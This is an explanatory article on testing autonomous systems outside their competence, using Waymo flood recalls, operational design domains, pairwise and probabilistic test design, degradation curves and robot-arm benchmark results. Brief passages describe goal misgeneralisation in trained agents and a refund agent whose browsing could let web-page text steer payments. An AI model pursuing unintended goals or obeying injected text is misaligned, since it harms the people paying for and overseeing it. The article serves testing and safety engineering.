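# Testing how autonomous systems fail, and why they act as they do, in situations beyond their training

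## What it means for an autonomous system to be outside its competence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, survey drones and language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and acts through software tools. Engineers build such a system for a stated range of conditions, but sooner or later it meets others. Testing it for those conditions means finding out how it behaves beyond the limits of its training or design, and what in its workings causes that behavior.

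A recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, illustrates both tasks. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then washed the car into Salado Creek, injuring no one, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

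So detection worked, but the decision that followed failed. The cause is harder to determine, and Waymo left the form's space for describing it blank. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where the cars could drive while engineers worked on a final remedy. The regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), asked for an amended report with the missing remedy.

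### From sensing to acting

Engineers locate a fault of this kind by breaking the decision into stages. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the US Department of Defense, divides it into perception (working out what is there), reasoning (working out what that implies) and selection (choosing an action). The system then acts, which changes the scene, and the cycle repeats. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) instead uses observe, orient, decide and act, a scheme from military planning. In both schemes, each stage contains decisions of its own. For example, before a car's software can choose whether to brake for an object, it has to decide whether a sensor signal comes from an object and, if so, what kind.

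On the flooded road, perception would turn the sensor signals into something like "water across the lane, possibly too deep". Reasoning would estimate what will happen if the car drives on, stops or turns off. Selection would pick one of these, weighing the danger of the water against the danger of standing still on a fast road, and the brakes and steering would carry it out. Waymo places the fault somewhere after perception but doesn't identify the stage. The error may have been in reasoning, if the car wrongly predicted that it could get through at low speed, or in selection, if it predicted the outcome correctly and still ranked slowing above stopping.

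All the stages draw on a world model, the system's internal record of its surroundings and of itself. Sparrow and colleagues treat it as a database whose possible contents the designers fix in advance, and they distinguish two faults that can lead to bad decisions. The world model can be incorrect, meaning that it contradicts the actual scene, or incomplete, meaning that it lacks something a good decision needs, even if every entry is accurate. In their example, a car that records only the grip of its wheels may brake badly on ice, where the temperature, the recent weather or the type of road surface would have helped. On a flooded road, the equivalent would be a world model that records water but not its depth. No selection rule could reliably make good decisions from such a record, so a tester who blamed the rule would try to fix the wrong part of the system.

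Faults can also occur in more than one stage. A later Waymo recall concerned construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the remedy improved recognition of the zones and gave them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, so the company evidently found problems in both perception and selection. Sparrow and colleagues note that in some AI designs the stages do not separate cleanly, which makes this kind of diagnosis harder.

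### Training, design and competence

People use "outside its competence" to mean outside any of three different boundaries. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data or simulations from which the system learned. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, tasks, permissions) in which the designers intend the system to work. The competence boundary is the line beyond which the system no longer performs acceptably. Designers can write down the operational design domain at the start of a project, but they can only learn where the competence boundary lies from tests or accidents.

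*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market to show how operational design domain, training distribution and competence differ. A rare European sign is inside the operational design domain, but it may appear in so few training images that the detector never learns it, which for practical purposes puts it outside the training distribution. A Chinese sign is outside both. The paper also describes a sign that the training data covered but the detector failed to learn, because the developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. A system may therefore not be competent to handle an input even when that input is inside both its domain and its training data. A learned system can also sometimes handle inputs it never met in training, so testers cannot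 determine the limits of its competence from the training data.

One way a system can leave its training distribution is through covariate shift. Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and *y* its correct label. In a covariate shift, *p(x)*, the probability of meeting each input, changes, while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Pedestrians look different in the new images, but their correct label is the same. Rain heavier than the designers anticipated can have the same effect.

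In San Antonio, Waymo's approved scope of operation did not yet exclude the conditions that the car met. Waymo excluded more of them the same day, which narrowed the operational design domain towards the competence boundary but did not make the cars any better at handling water. A regulator can also narrow the domain without changing the cars' skill. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents with emergency vehicles and construction sites, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

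If a system's domain depends on the weather, someone or something must also know the weather in time. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a storm later in May 2026 flooded Atlanta streets before the authorities had sent a flash flood advisory, and that several Waymo cars got into difficulty despite the new restrictions. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, and got no answer. Users may also deliberately take a system outside its domain. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle intended for fully marked US roads that a later mission sends to Britain, where traffic drives on the left, or to roads with no markings.

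### Incapacity, bad choices and wrong goals

A system that performs badly in a new situation may have lost its skills, perceived the scene accurately but used that information badly, or skilfully pursued the wrong goal. Testers need to distinguish these failures because they need different fixes.

The most straightforward of these failures is a capability failure, in which the system's skills stop working. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper on the risks of advanced machine learning, uses the term "capability misgeneralisation" for a policy that acts incompetently out-of-distribution. In the paper, a policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns what a system observes into actions. Out-of-distribution situations differ from the training distribution in a way that may matter to behaviour. For example, a self-driving car has a capability failure when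 it cannot make out water on a dark road.

By contrast, Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. The San Antonio car is the natural candidate, but the standard is demanding, and "potentially untraversable" falls short of a complete understanding. A tester would want to see the car's world model before settling on this diagnosis. The same question applies to the Waymo cars recalled in 2025 because they stopped for school buses and then set off too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

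In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an aim that its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers a provisional definition with two conditions. In the test setting, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with another. The system need not represent a goal internally or desire it. In one experiment, an agent in a game where keys open boxes went on competently collecting keys at test time, when most of them were no longer useful. Another agent, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), could still complete game levels skilfully but no longer aimed to collect the coin.

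A better predictive model of the world would probably reduce capability failures. If the goal is wrong, the improvements that usually help a system generalise may have no effect or do harm, since a more capable system can pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Fixing poor choices requires work on the rules or priorities that rank the options.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that goal and capability misgeneralisation are often hard to tell apart in real settings, where a wrong goal may itself produce incompetent behaviour, and that researchers cannot yet show conclusively that the systems in the published examples learned a different goal. The two-condition definition is also only as clear as the word "capability", as its authors acknowledge. These objections seem right, and they are reasons not to label a failure confidently after a single incident.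 They are less of a problem for using the three failures as rival hypotheses, because each predicts something different about the next test.

The Atlanta incident shows how hard it can be to determine from a single incident why a system failed. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in a Waymo taxi that, by her account, drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The San Antonio car had slowed first, but to a bystander the outcome would look the same in both cases, with a taxi standing in a flood. The public evidence does not establish whether the Atlanta car failed to detect the water or detected it and classed it as shallow.

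### Gradual and sudden failure

How a system fails matters too. In graceful degradation, performance declines gradually as conditions worsen or parts fail, and the system ends in a safe state, which engineers call the fallback state. It might park, hover, stop or ask a person for help. A car that degrades gracefully in a rainstorm might slow down, then keep off faster roads, then pull over and wait. In an abrupt failure, performance stays normal until it collapses with little warning. Autonomous systems are prone to this because, as Sparrow and colleagues note, their responses to changes in input can be highly nonlinear. Good performance in light and moderate rain is therefore weak evidence of good performance in heavy rain.

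The San Antonio car completed only the first part of graceful degradation. It slowed, but it then entered the water instead of reaching a safe state. An attempt to reach a fallback state can also go wrong. Knudsen's trouble began when her taxi tried to pull over for safety, pulled into a flooded church parking lot and got stuck until a customer service agent reversed it out.

The opposite error occurred in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo suspended its service that day (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (Engadget, 2026) describes the stalled cars as "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, a phrase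 that happens to distinguish a capability failure from a choice.

Part of this may be a trade-off that no engineer can remove. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of a radar for slow-moving targets, where a higher detection threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Similarly, a rule that stopped a car at any doubtful water would have kept the San Antonio taxi out of the creek, but it would also strand more cars in passable streets. The problem grows with the size of the fleet, because machines that share a design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment, whereas human drivers at the same flooded junction would make different mistakes.

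### More situations than anyone can try

An autonomous system can't be tested in every situation it might meet, because there are too many. Suppose that 20 conditions affect a car's behaviour and that each can take 5 values, such as five levels of rain from none to torrential. The number of combinations is 5^20, or about 95 trillion. A simulator running a million tests every second would need about three years to test them all. With 25 conditions, it would need more than nine thousand years. Engineers call this growth the state-space explosion. Twenty conditions is a reasonable figure, since the Department of Defense guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone, in addition to those for terrain, traffic and other people. The count also leaves out the order and timing of events and the contents of the system's memory.

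Sampling is the usual way to deal with such numbers. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because the thousand are drawn from a known population by a known method. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems generally lack an equivalent, since nobody knows how often each combination of conditions will occur in use. They exempt simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a threshold on an easily understood sensor and which traditional testing works well for.

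If testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations, how much they learn from each one matters. In black-box testing, they give the system inputs and record what it does, without looking inside it. The Department of Defense guidebook points out that such tests might show a car stopping at every stop sign on a track without revealing that it stops for anything in a certain shade of red.

In white-box testing, testers can also see the system's internal structure, such as its code and the values that pass between its stages. Software engineers traditionally use that access to test a program more exhaustively, but Sparrow and colleagues think exhaustive testing is infeasible for advanced autonomous systems and want to use the access for diagnosis instead.

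Diagnosis matters because testers can apply a result from one flooded road to another only if they know what caused it. For any situation beyond the system's competence, they therefore need to find out both what the system will do and why.

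## Deciding what to test and what counts as acceptable behaviour

Before testing starts, someone has to write down the conditions in which the system should work, and what counts as passing both inside and outside those conditions. Otherwise two testers can watch the same car slow down in front of a flood and disagree about whether it did well.

### Writing down the operational design domain

For road vehicles, engineers can follow standard 34503 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), which is intended mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only within stated conditions. The British specification that preceded it, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), divides an operational design domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as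 roads, junctions and traffic lights. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) has since turned the British specification into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

The engineers start by listing conditions under these headings. ISO's heading for environmental conditions, for instance, covers temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity. Khastgir adds the rule that anyone who names a broad heading is committed to everything beneath it, so a developer who writes "junctions" has also included roundabouts.

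Each condition then needs a range, in units that two people would measure the same way, such as millimetres of rain per hour rather than "heavy rain". It also helps to name the sensor or data source that will show, during a trip, whether the vehicle has gone outside that range, because an official warning can come too late, as it did in Atlanta.

Some limits depend on one another. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Other combinations may be prohibited. For example, a car might be allowed to drive on motorways and in snow, but not on motorways when it is snowing. ISO's format allows for inclusions, exclusions and such conditional statements.

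The next step is a comparison with the place where the system will work, which ISO calls the target operational domain. ISO acknowledges that no practical definition will cover everything that can occur there, so it requires an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

The last comparison is with the training data. Engineers can label each training example with the same conditions and values, then count the examples of each combination. Suppose night driving in heavy rain will make up 2% of a car's work, but only 40 of its million training images show it, rather than a proportionate 20,000. The developers can collect more images, exclude heavy rain at night from the domain, or keep it and test it more thoroughly. Engineers have good reason to test combinations with few examples first, although having many examples does not prove that the system is competent.

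The same procedure works for a language-model agent, although its domain consists largely of tasks, tools, permissions and the systems it may access. The table compares a driverless taxi with an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Both examples and their numbers are invented.

| | Driverless taxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry passengers between kerbside stops | Decide refund requests for orders less than 90 days old |
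| Tools | Steering, brakes, lights, horn | Order search, refund form, email |
| Permissions | May cross a solid line only to pass an obstruction | May refund up to $200; may not edit customer records |
| Places or systems | Mapped city streets with limits up to 40 mph | Order database, refund system, support mailbox |
| Surroundings | Rain up to 10 mm per hour | Requests in English or Spanish |
| Forbidden combination | Rain above 5 mm per hour on streets without lighting | Issuing a refund after opening a customer's web link in the same session |
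| Outside the domain | Slow down, leave the traffic lane, park, call remote staff | Change nothing more, record the steps taken, pass the case to a person |

The agent is forbidden to combine opening links with paying refunds because a web page can contain text that the agent treats as instructions. Each action may be acceptable on its own, but together they let a stranger's text influence a payment.

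A shop can enforce much of this domain by withholding passwords from the system, which gives it a kind of control that a taxi company does not have over rain. Withholding passwords does not enforce limits that need judgement, such as telling a refund request from the start of a legal claim. The comparison with training data is also harder, because a shop that buys its language model from a supplier may not know what data the model was trained on. It would have to use records of its own trials instead.

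### Requirements that a system can fail

"The vehicle shall behave safely" is not a testable requirement, because no observation would settle whether the vehicle had met it. Slowing down before the flood in San Antonio and stopping in front of the water in San Francisco were both arguably cautious, so a tester with only this requirement could have defended either choice beforehand.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It gives the example of systems engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while grasping a tool. If they lack expertise in autonomy, they may add detail until the requirements forbid the arm to contact objects but also require it to grasp the tool. Listing the objects to avoid doesn't help much, since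 the list can't include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or the engineers may remove each behavioural requirement as untestable and keep only a general statement, from which the designer cannot work out what the arm needs to do.

The guidebook recommends specifying what the system should achieve, and specifying how only if the method matters too. It also recommends stating which decisions the system should make, using measurable goals where possible and checking the requirements for conflicts. For the arm, the requirements might be: "Grasp the tool within 20 seconds. Touch nothing else with a force above 5 newtons. If no such path exists, hold still and alert the operator." The numbers are again invented, but a tester could check them with a stopwatch and a force sensor.

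According to the guidebook, complete requirements must specify both the available actions and when each is correct, because the same behaviour can be desirable in one situation and wrong in another. This is difficult because, as it also says, knowing all those situations in advance is effectively impossible. The most practical way round this is a requirement for behaviour outside the domain, which gives the system a default for situations the engineers failed to list.

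Khastgir sets out the options for a vehicle that is about to leave its domain. It can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. It can also switch to a degraded mode, for example with a lower top speed, or ask the driver, if there is one, to take over. A software agent can also stop and ask a person, often with less risk than a vehicle, because a half-finished task such as a refund request usually stays unchanged while the person decides.

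A requirement is testable only if it specifies the trigger, the response, the time allowed and the final state. A requirement for floods might read: "If water covers the lane and the car cannot establish that the water is less than 10 cm deep, the car must stop at least 5 metres before it and contact remote staff within 20 seconds." Someone must also decide what the car should do if fast traffic is close behind, and how long it may block the lane. These are choices about acceptable risk, so engineers shouldn't let them depend on how the software happens to behave.

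ISO requires testers to compare their scenarios with the written domain, and recommends including some outside it to guard against misuse. Scenarios at the boundary also matter because they show whether the system switches itself on and off at the right point. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests warning the operator near the boundary, or designing for a somewhat wider range than anyone expects to need. It cautions that the boundary may be hard to detect and that how to validate such domains remains an open research question.

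A measurable acceptance criterion can still be wrong. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the detector misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. The remedy is to set the limit for each group and test each separately.

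### Choosing the situations

The quickest way to find test situations is to ask people who know the work to list them. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends drawing the system's tasks as storyboards and checking them with operators, which should catch many mistaken assumptions. The guidebook also notes that the result is limited by what the experts know, and that people often unconsciously assume a machine will do a task the way a person does. An experienced driver may therefore list black ice but leave out a reflection that only a camera would mistake for a car.

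Incident records can contain situations that no expert thought of, but they only cover places where the system has operated. A fleet that stays off freeways will have no freeway incidents, however badly it would drive there. The records may also omit the cause, as Waymo's flood report did, so testers have to guess which features of the scene to reproduce.

Combinatorial designs are more systematic. Suppose ten conditions matter and testers have divided each into four values, such as no, light, moderate and heavy rain. That gives 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testers can try fewer of them by using a pairwise design, in which every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of every other condition.

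Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so the design must cover 45 × 16 = 720 combinations. Each test sets all ten conditions and therefore covers 45 combinations, so any design needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

In fact 16 is too few here. Sixteen tests would have to cover each value pair exactly once, and with four values per condition such a design, called an orthogonal array, exists for at most five conditions. It can still serve as a building block:

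1. Take the 16-test array for conditions 1 to 5, and let conditions 6 to 10 copy their values. This covers every value pair except those in which a condition and its own copy differ.
2. Add tests in which conditions 1 to 5 all take one value and conditions 6 to 10 all take a different one. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the two values, so this takes 12 tests.

The result is a working design of 28 tests, and a computer search may find a smaller one. Impossible combinations make the design harder to construct. If a test calls for snow at 30 °C, the testers have to replace it without losing the other 44 value pairs it covered.

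A pairwise design cuts the number of tests from a million to 28, but it can miss failures that occur only when three or more conditions combine. For example, a car might drive into floodwater only when it is dark, the water is still and no vehicle ahead shows how deep it is. The ten conditions form 120 groups of three, each with 64 possible combinations of values, which gives 7,680 three-way combinations. Each test covers one combination from each group, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360, fewer than half. Covering them all would take at least 64 tests, and covering every four-way combination would take at least 256.

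Testing more combinations would still miss some failures. The design does not vary the order of events unless the testers make order one of the conditions. It treats all moderate rain as the same, even if the system fails only near the top of the range. A fault that appears once in a hundred identical runs will probably not show up in a single run. If nobody listed standing water as a condition, no combination of the other ten will include it.

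### Sampling from a model of the domain

Pairwise results also can't be used to estimate how often the system will fail in use, because the design gives rare and common values similar weight. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. In Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the program would be right 90.7% of the time.

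His alternative is to attach probabilities to a structured description of the domain. For an automatic train, the description includes the track, the signals, the weather and the people or vehicles nearby. Each property has a few classes, such as gentle or sharp curves, and each combination of classes is an abstract test case. A program draws these cases at random according to their probability, then fills in exact values, such as a particular curve radius.

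The probabilities are hard to obtain. Conditions depend on each other (for example, fewer pedestrians are out in the rain), and the tables describing these dependencies grow quickly. If one condition depends on three others with four values each, its table needs 64 distributions. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller specifies only how often each value occurs on its own and a simple function for each dependency. An algorithm then computes the full Bayesian network, a graph that links each condition to those that influence it.

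The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock proposes dividing it until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, though he admits this is hardly achievable with realistic resources.

This partly answers Sparrow and colleagues' objection that nobody knows how often each combination will occur. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models gave much better estimates than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments. Those experiments used a simple example, so they offer only modest support for applying the method to city traffic. Still, the model makes its assumptions about frequency explicit, so others can check them against data.

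Its main weakness is that it is likely to miss rare dangers. If a situation occurs once in a million trips, 10,000 randomly drawn trips have about a 1% chance of including it. Like a pairwise design, the model also omits anything its developers failed to describe.

Wiesbrock argues that a single counterexample cannot show a learned system to be defective, since every such system makes some errors. That is reasonable when a program labels a cat as a dog, but less convincing when the failure is severe. Waymo restricted its cars after the San Antonio incident without waiting for a failure rate. Testers should deliberately include rare and dangerous combinations of conditions when looking for faults, and use random sampling when they need a failure rate.

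Existing results can sometimes serve both purposes. Wiesbrock shows how to reweight them by the probability of each class, which would have given both pet testers a figure of 90.7%. This requires tests in every class that occurs with appreciable probability, so 28 tests could be enough only if the domain were divided into a few broad classes.

### Choosing where to test

Testers can try a situation in a simulator, on a closed site, in a mixture of the two or in open operation. The choice depends on how much harm a failure could do, how many runs they need and whether a simulator reproduces the conditions that affect the result.

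Simulation suits dangerous situations and large numbers of runs, although testers still have to check whether the failures it produces are real. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the system's actual software in the simulator and comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. It also notes that some decision software runs only in real time, which can limit the number of runs. If each test took 30 seconds, the 28 pairwise tests would take 14 minutes on one machine, while all 1,048,576 combinations would take almost a year.

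A closed site is the better choice when the outcome depends on physical effects that the simulator represents poorly. For a flooded road, these might include how water reflects a sensor's signal or the depth at which tyres lose grip. Tests there are slower and more expensive, so testers often begin with a cheaper vehicle that runs the same software. For aircraft, the guidebook describes moving from simulated physics to small drones, then to a fighter that stands in for the final aircraft.

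Mixed testing combines live equipment with virtual elements, which often involve people in simulated surroundings, and constructive elements, which are computer models. For example, a real car could approach real water on a test track while its software receives signals from simulated traffic closing in behind. Testers could see whether the car stops or drives on, without putting another driver at risk. The guidebook advises starting mostly with models and adding live elements as the system matures, but warns that joining the parts is technically difficult.

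The refund agent's equivalent of a closed site is a copy of the shop's systems with invented customers. The shop could then let the agent draft decisions on real requests while staff approve each payment. This would expose the agent to the way customers actually write, and a bad decision would waste only some staff time.

Open operation is the setting most likely to produce situations that nobody listed, but it puts other people at risk. It therefore makes sense only if the system has already passed tests elsewhere, stays within a narrow domain and has a fallback that testers have seen work. Testers can also use records from open operation to estimate how often each condition occurs, correct the probabilities in their model and choose the next round of tests.

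## Changing conditions and disabling parts in controlled steps

Once testers have defined a domain, a set of requirements and a list of situations, they can worsen a condition in small steps or disable a part of the system. Both kinds of test need ordinary runs for comparison, because a car that fails on 5% of its trips in the rain may also fail on 5% in the dry.

### Drawing a degradation curve

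A degradation curve is a graph of performance against the severity of one condition. To draw one, testers:

1. Choose a condition with a measurable unit and hold everything else at ordinary values.
2. Choose steps that run from normal operation to well beyond the limit of the domain.
3. Run the system many times at each step, varying incidental details such as the starting position and the timing of other traffic.
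4. Count the acceptable runs and calculate how uncertain each success rate is.

The driverless taxi in the earlier example has a domain limit of 10 mm of rain per hour. Suppose its testers simulate 100 trips at each of six rainfall rates, and accept a trip if the car completes it safely or reaches its fallback state. The counts here are invented.

| Rain (mm per hour) | Acceptable trips out of 100 | 95% interval |
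|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 95–100% |
| 5 | 98 | 93–99% |
| 10 | 97 | 92–99% |
| 15 | 91 | 84–95% |
| 20 | 62 | 52–71% |
| 25 | 23 | 16–32% |

Each interval, calculated with Wilson's formula, contains the underlying success rates that fit the count reasonably well. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, the limits are (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*). The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Trips down the same street are not fully independent, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred trips down different streets.

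If the requirement is 90% acceptable trips, the car meets it up to 10 mm of rain per hour, where the whole interval lies above 90%, and fails it at 20 mm, while the result at 15 mm is undecided. The competence boundary for rain therefore lies between 10 and 20 mm per hour. Settling the result at 15 mm would take more than 500 trips if the success rate stayed at 91%, because 500 trips would still give an interval of 88–93%. Adding steps at 12 and 18 mm, or leaving the domain limit at 10, may take fewer trips.

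The steepness of the curve also matters. The car loses only 2 percentage points between 0 and 10 mm, but 29 points between 15 and 20 mm, or nearly 6 points per millimetre. In that range, if a rain gauge reads 3 mm too low, the car could perform about 17 points worse than expected.

Testers can check whether a car degrades gracefully by plotting completed trips and safe stops separately. If it does, safe stops replace completed trips as the rain gets heavier, so the combined rate stays high. At 25 mm, 77 of this car's 100 trips ended with neither a safe arrival nor a safe stop, so it doesn't degrade gracefully.

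### Two changes at once

A curve for each condition can still miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the testers also try the taxi on streets without lighting, again with 100 trips per cell:

| | Lit street | Unlit street |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99 | 96 |
| Rain, 10 mm per hour | 97 | 70 |

Rain alone lowers the car's success rate from 99% to 97%, and darkness alone lowers it to 96%. If the two effects were independent, the success rate with both would be 0.99 × 97/99 × 96/99, or about 94%. The actual rate is 70%, with an interval of 60–78%. One possible explanation is that the car can rely on its laser scanner when darkness weakens its camera, and on its camera when rain weakens the scanner, but both sensors are weakened when it is dark and raining.

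### Robot arms under altered conditions

Researchers have run many tests of this kind on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these tests start from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 standard tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in where the objects start. A model can therefore score above 90% largely from memory.

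In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing seven conditions one at a time. The table shows the success rates (%) of three of the models.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
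| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Models that perform equally well under standard conditions fail under different changes to those conditions. Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but this may be because models made little use of them. Fei and colleagues found that on one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

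Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with nonsense instructions. When they replaced a request to put the salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", a model made nearly the same movements. When the bottle was gone, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. Their displacement test produced a real degradation curve. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while the newer π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. The abstract's description of a collapse to 0.0% is too sweeping, because π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs on one group of tasks with moved objects.

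*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparable study, complicates the idea that these models ignore language. It tests seven models on 22 kinds of change, each at three severities. Adding a single distracting clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%. A model that ignored its instruction could not have failed this way. Perhaps it had learned to tolerate some changes to the text while remaining very sensitive to others, though the two studies may also have used different trained versions of the model.

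Testing at several severity levels reveals differences that an average would hide. As Chen and colleagues increased motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, then 28.6%, then 2.2% of its normal success rate. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels. It had evidently lost about a third of its success by the mildest level and little more after that, so a tester would need gentler steps to find where the loss began. With 200 runs per point, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus 7 points, so small rises and dips are weak evidence of a real change.

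In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered only the robot's hardware and setup, for example by moving a camera, miscalibrating the arm or wearing down the gripper pads. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% without alterations to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at five increasing levels of severity. The average falls smoothly partly because it combines very harmful faults with harmless ones. At the middle level, success ranged from 44.8% with the camera in a new position to 93.1% with noise in the arm's reported position.

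Fei and colleagues also present curves over five difficulty levels, but they assigned tasks to levels according to how often four models succeeded at them. The curves therefore fall partly because of how the levels were defined. Levels based on physical measurements, such as degrees of camera rotation or millimetres of rain, avoid this problem because they don't depend on how models perform.

Scores have risen since 2025. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training succeeded on 69.6% of their 10,030 altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer model, also without extra training, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model after fine-tuning. Both models still score at least ten percentage points higher on the unaltered tasks.

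Combinations of changes remain a weak point. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, and it consistently succeeded less often than it would if the effects of the two changes were independent. They predicted that rate with essentially the same calculation as the one for the taxi in the dark and the rain.

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) went further by running the same 400 starting situations under six separate changes, then under all six together. At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under every change alone but failed under the combination in 13.5% of the situations. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under all six together. These two groups nearly cancel, so the overall rates differ by only 0.25 percentage points even though more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. A tester who used new situations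 for each condition could not have seen which outcomes changed.

Some such reversals may be due to chance if a model's output is partly random, as it was for three of the six models in the study but not for OpenVLA-OFT. Sawada and Kasahara also never tested just two changes together, so a developer can't use their results to identify which combination to fix.

### Comparing runs when nobody knows the right answer

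Testers can count successes only if they can recognise them. This is easy when the task is to put a bowl on a plate, but there may be no single correct speed for a car on a wet bend. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, compares two runs, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for either. The tester takes an input *x*, alters it in a known way to get *T(x)*, and checks whether the outputs *f(x)* and *f(T(x))* are related as they should be.

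Some relations require the output to stay the same. If a customer writes "5 March" instead of "March 5", the refund agent should reach the same decision. Others require the output to change in a certain direction. For example, moving a stopped lorry closer to the car should never make the car brake later. Testers need both because a robot arm that ignores its instructions will pass every test that harmlessly rewords them. It will fail when the tester names another object and expects the arm to move somewhere else.

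A violated relation proves an error in at least one of the runs, provided that the relation is sound. Unsound relations are easy to write. For example, a test should not require a car to steer the opposite way in a mirror image of a road, because the mirror image also puts the traffic on the wrong side. A satisfied relation proves little by itself, since a refund agent that wrongly rejects both wordings of a request still satisfies it.

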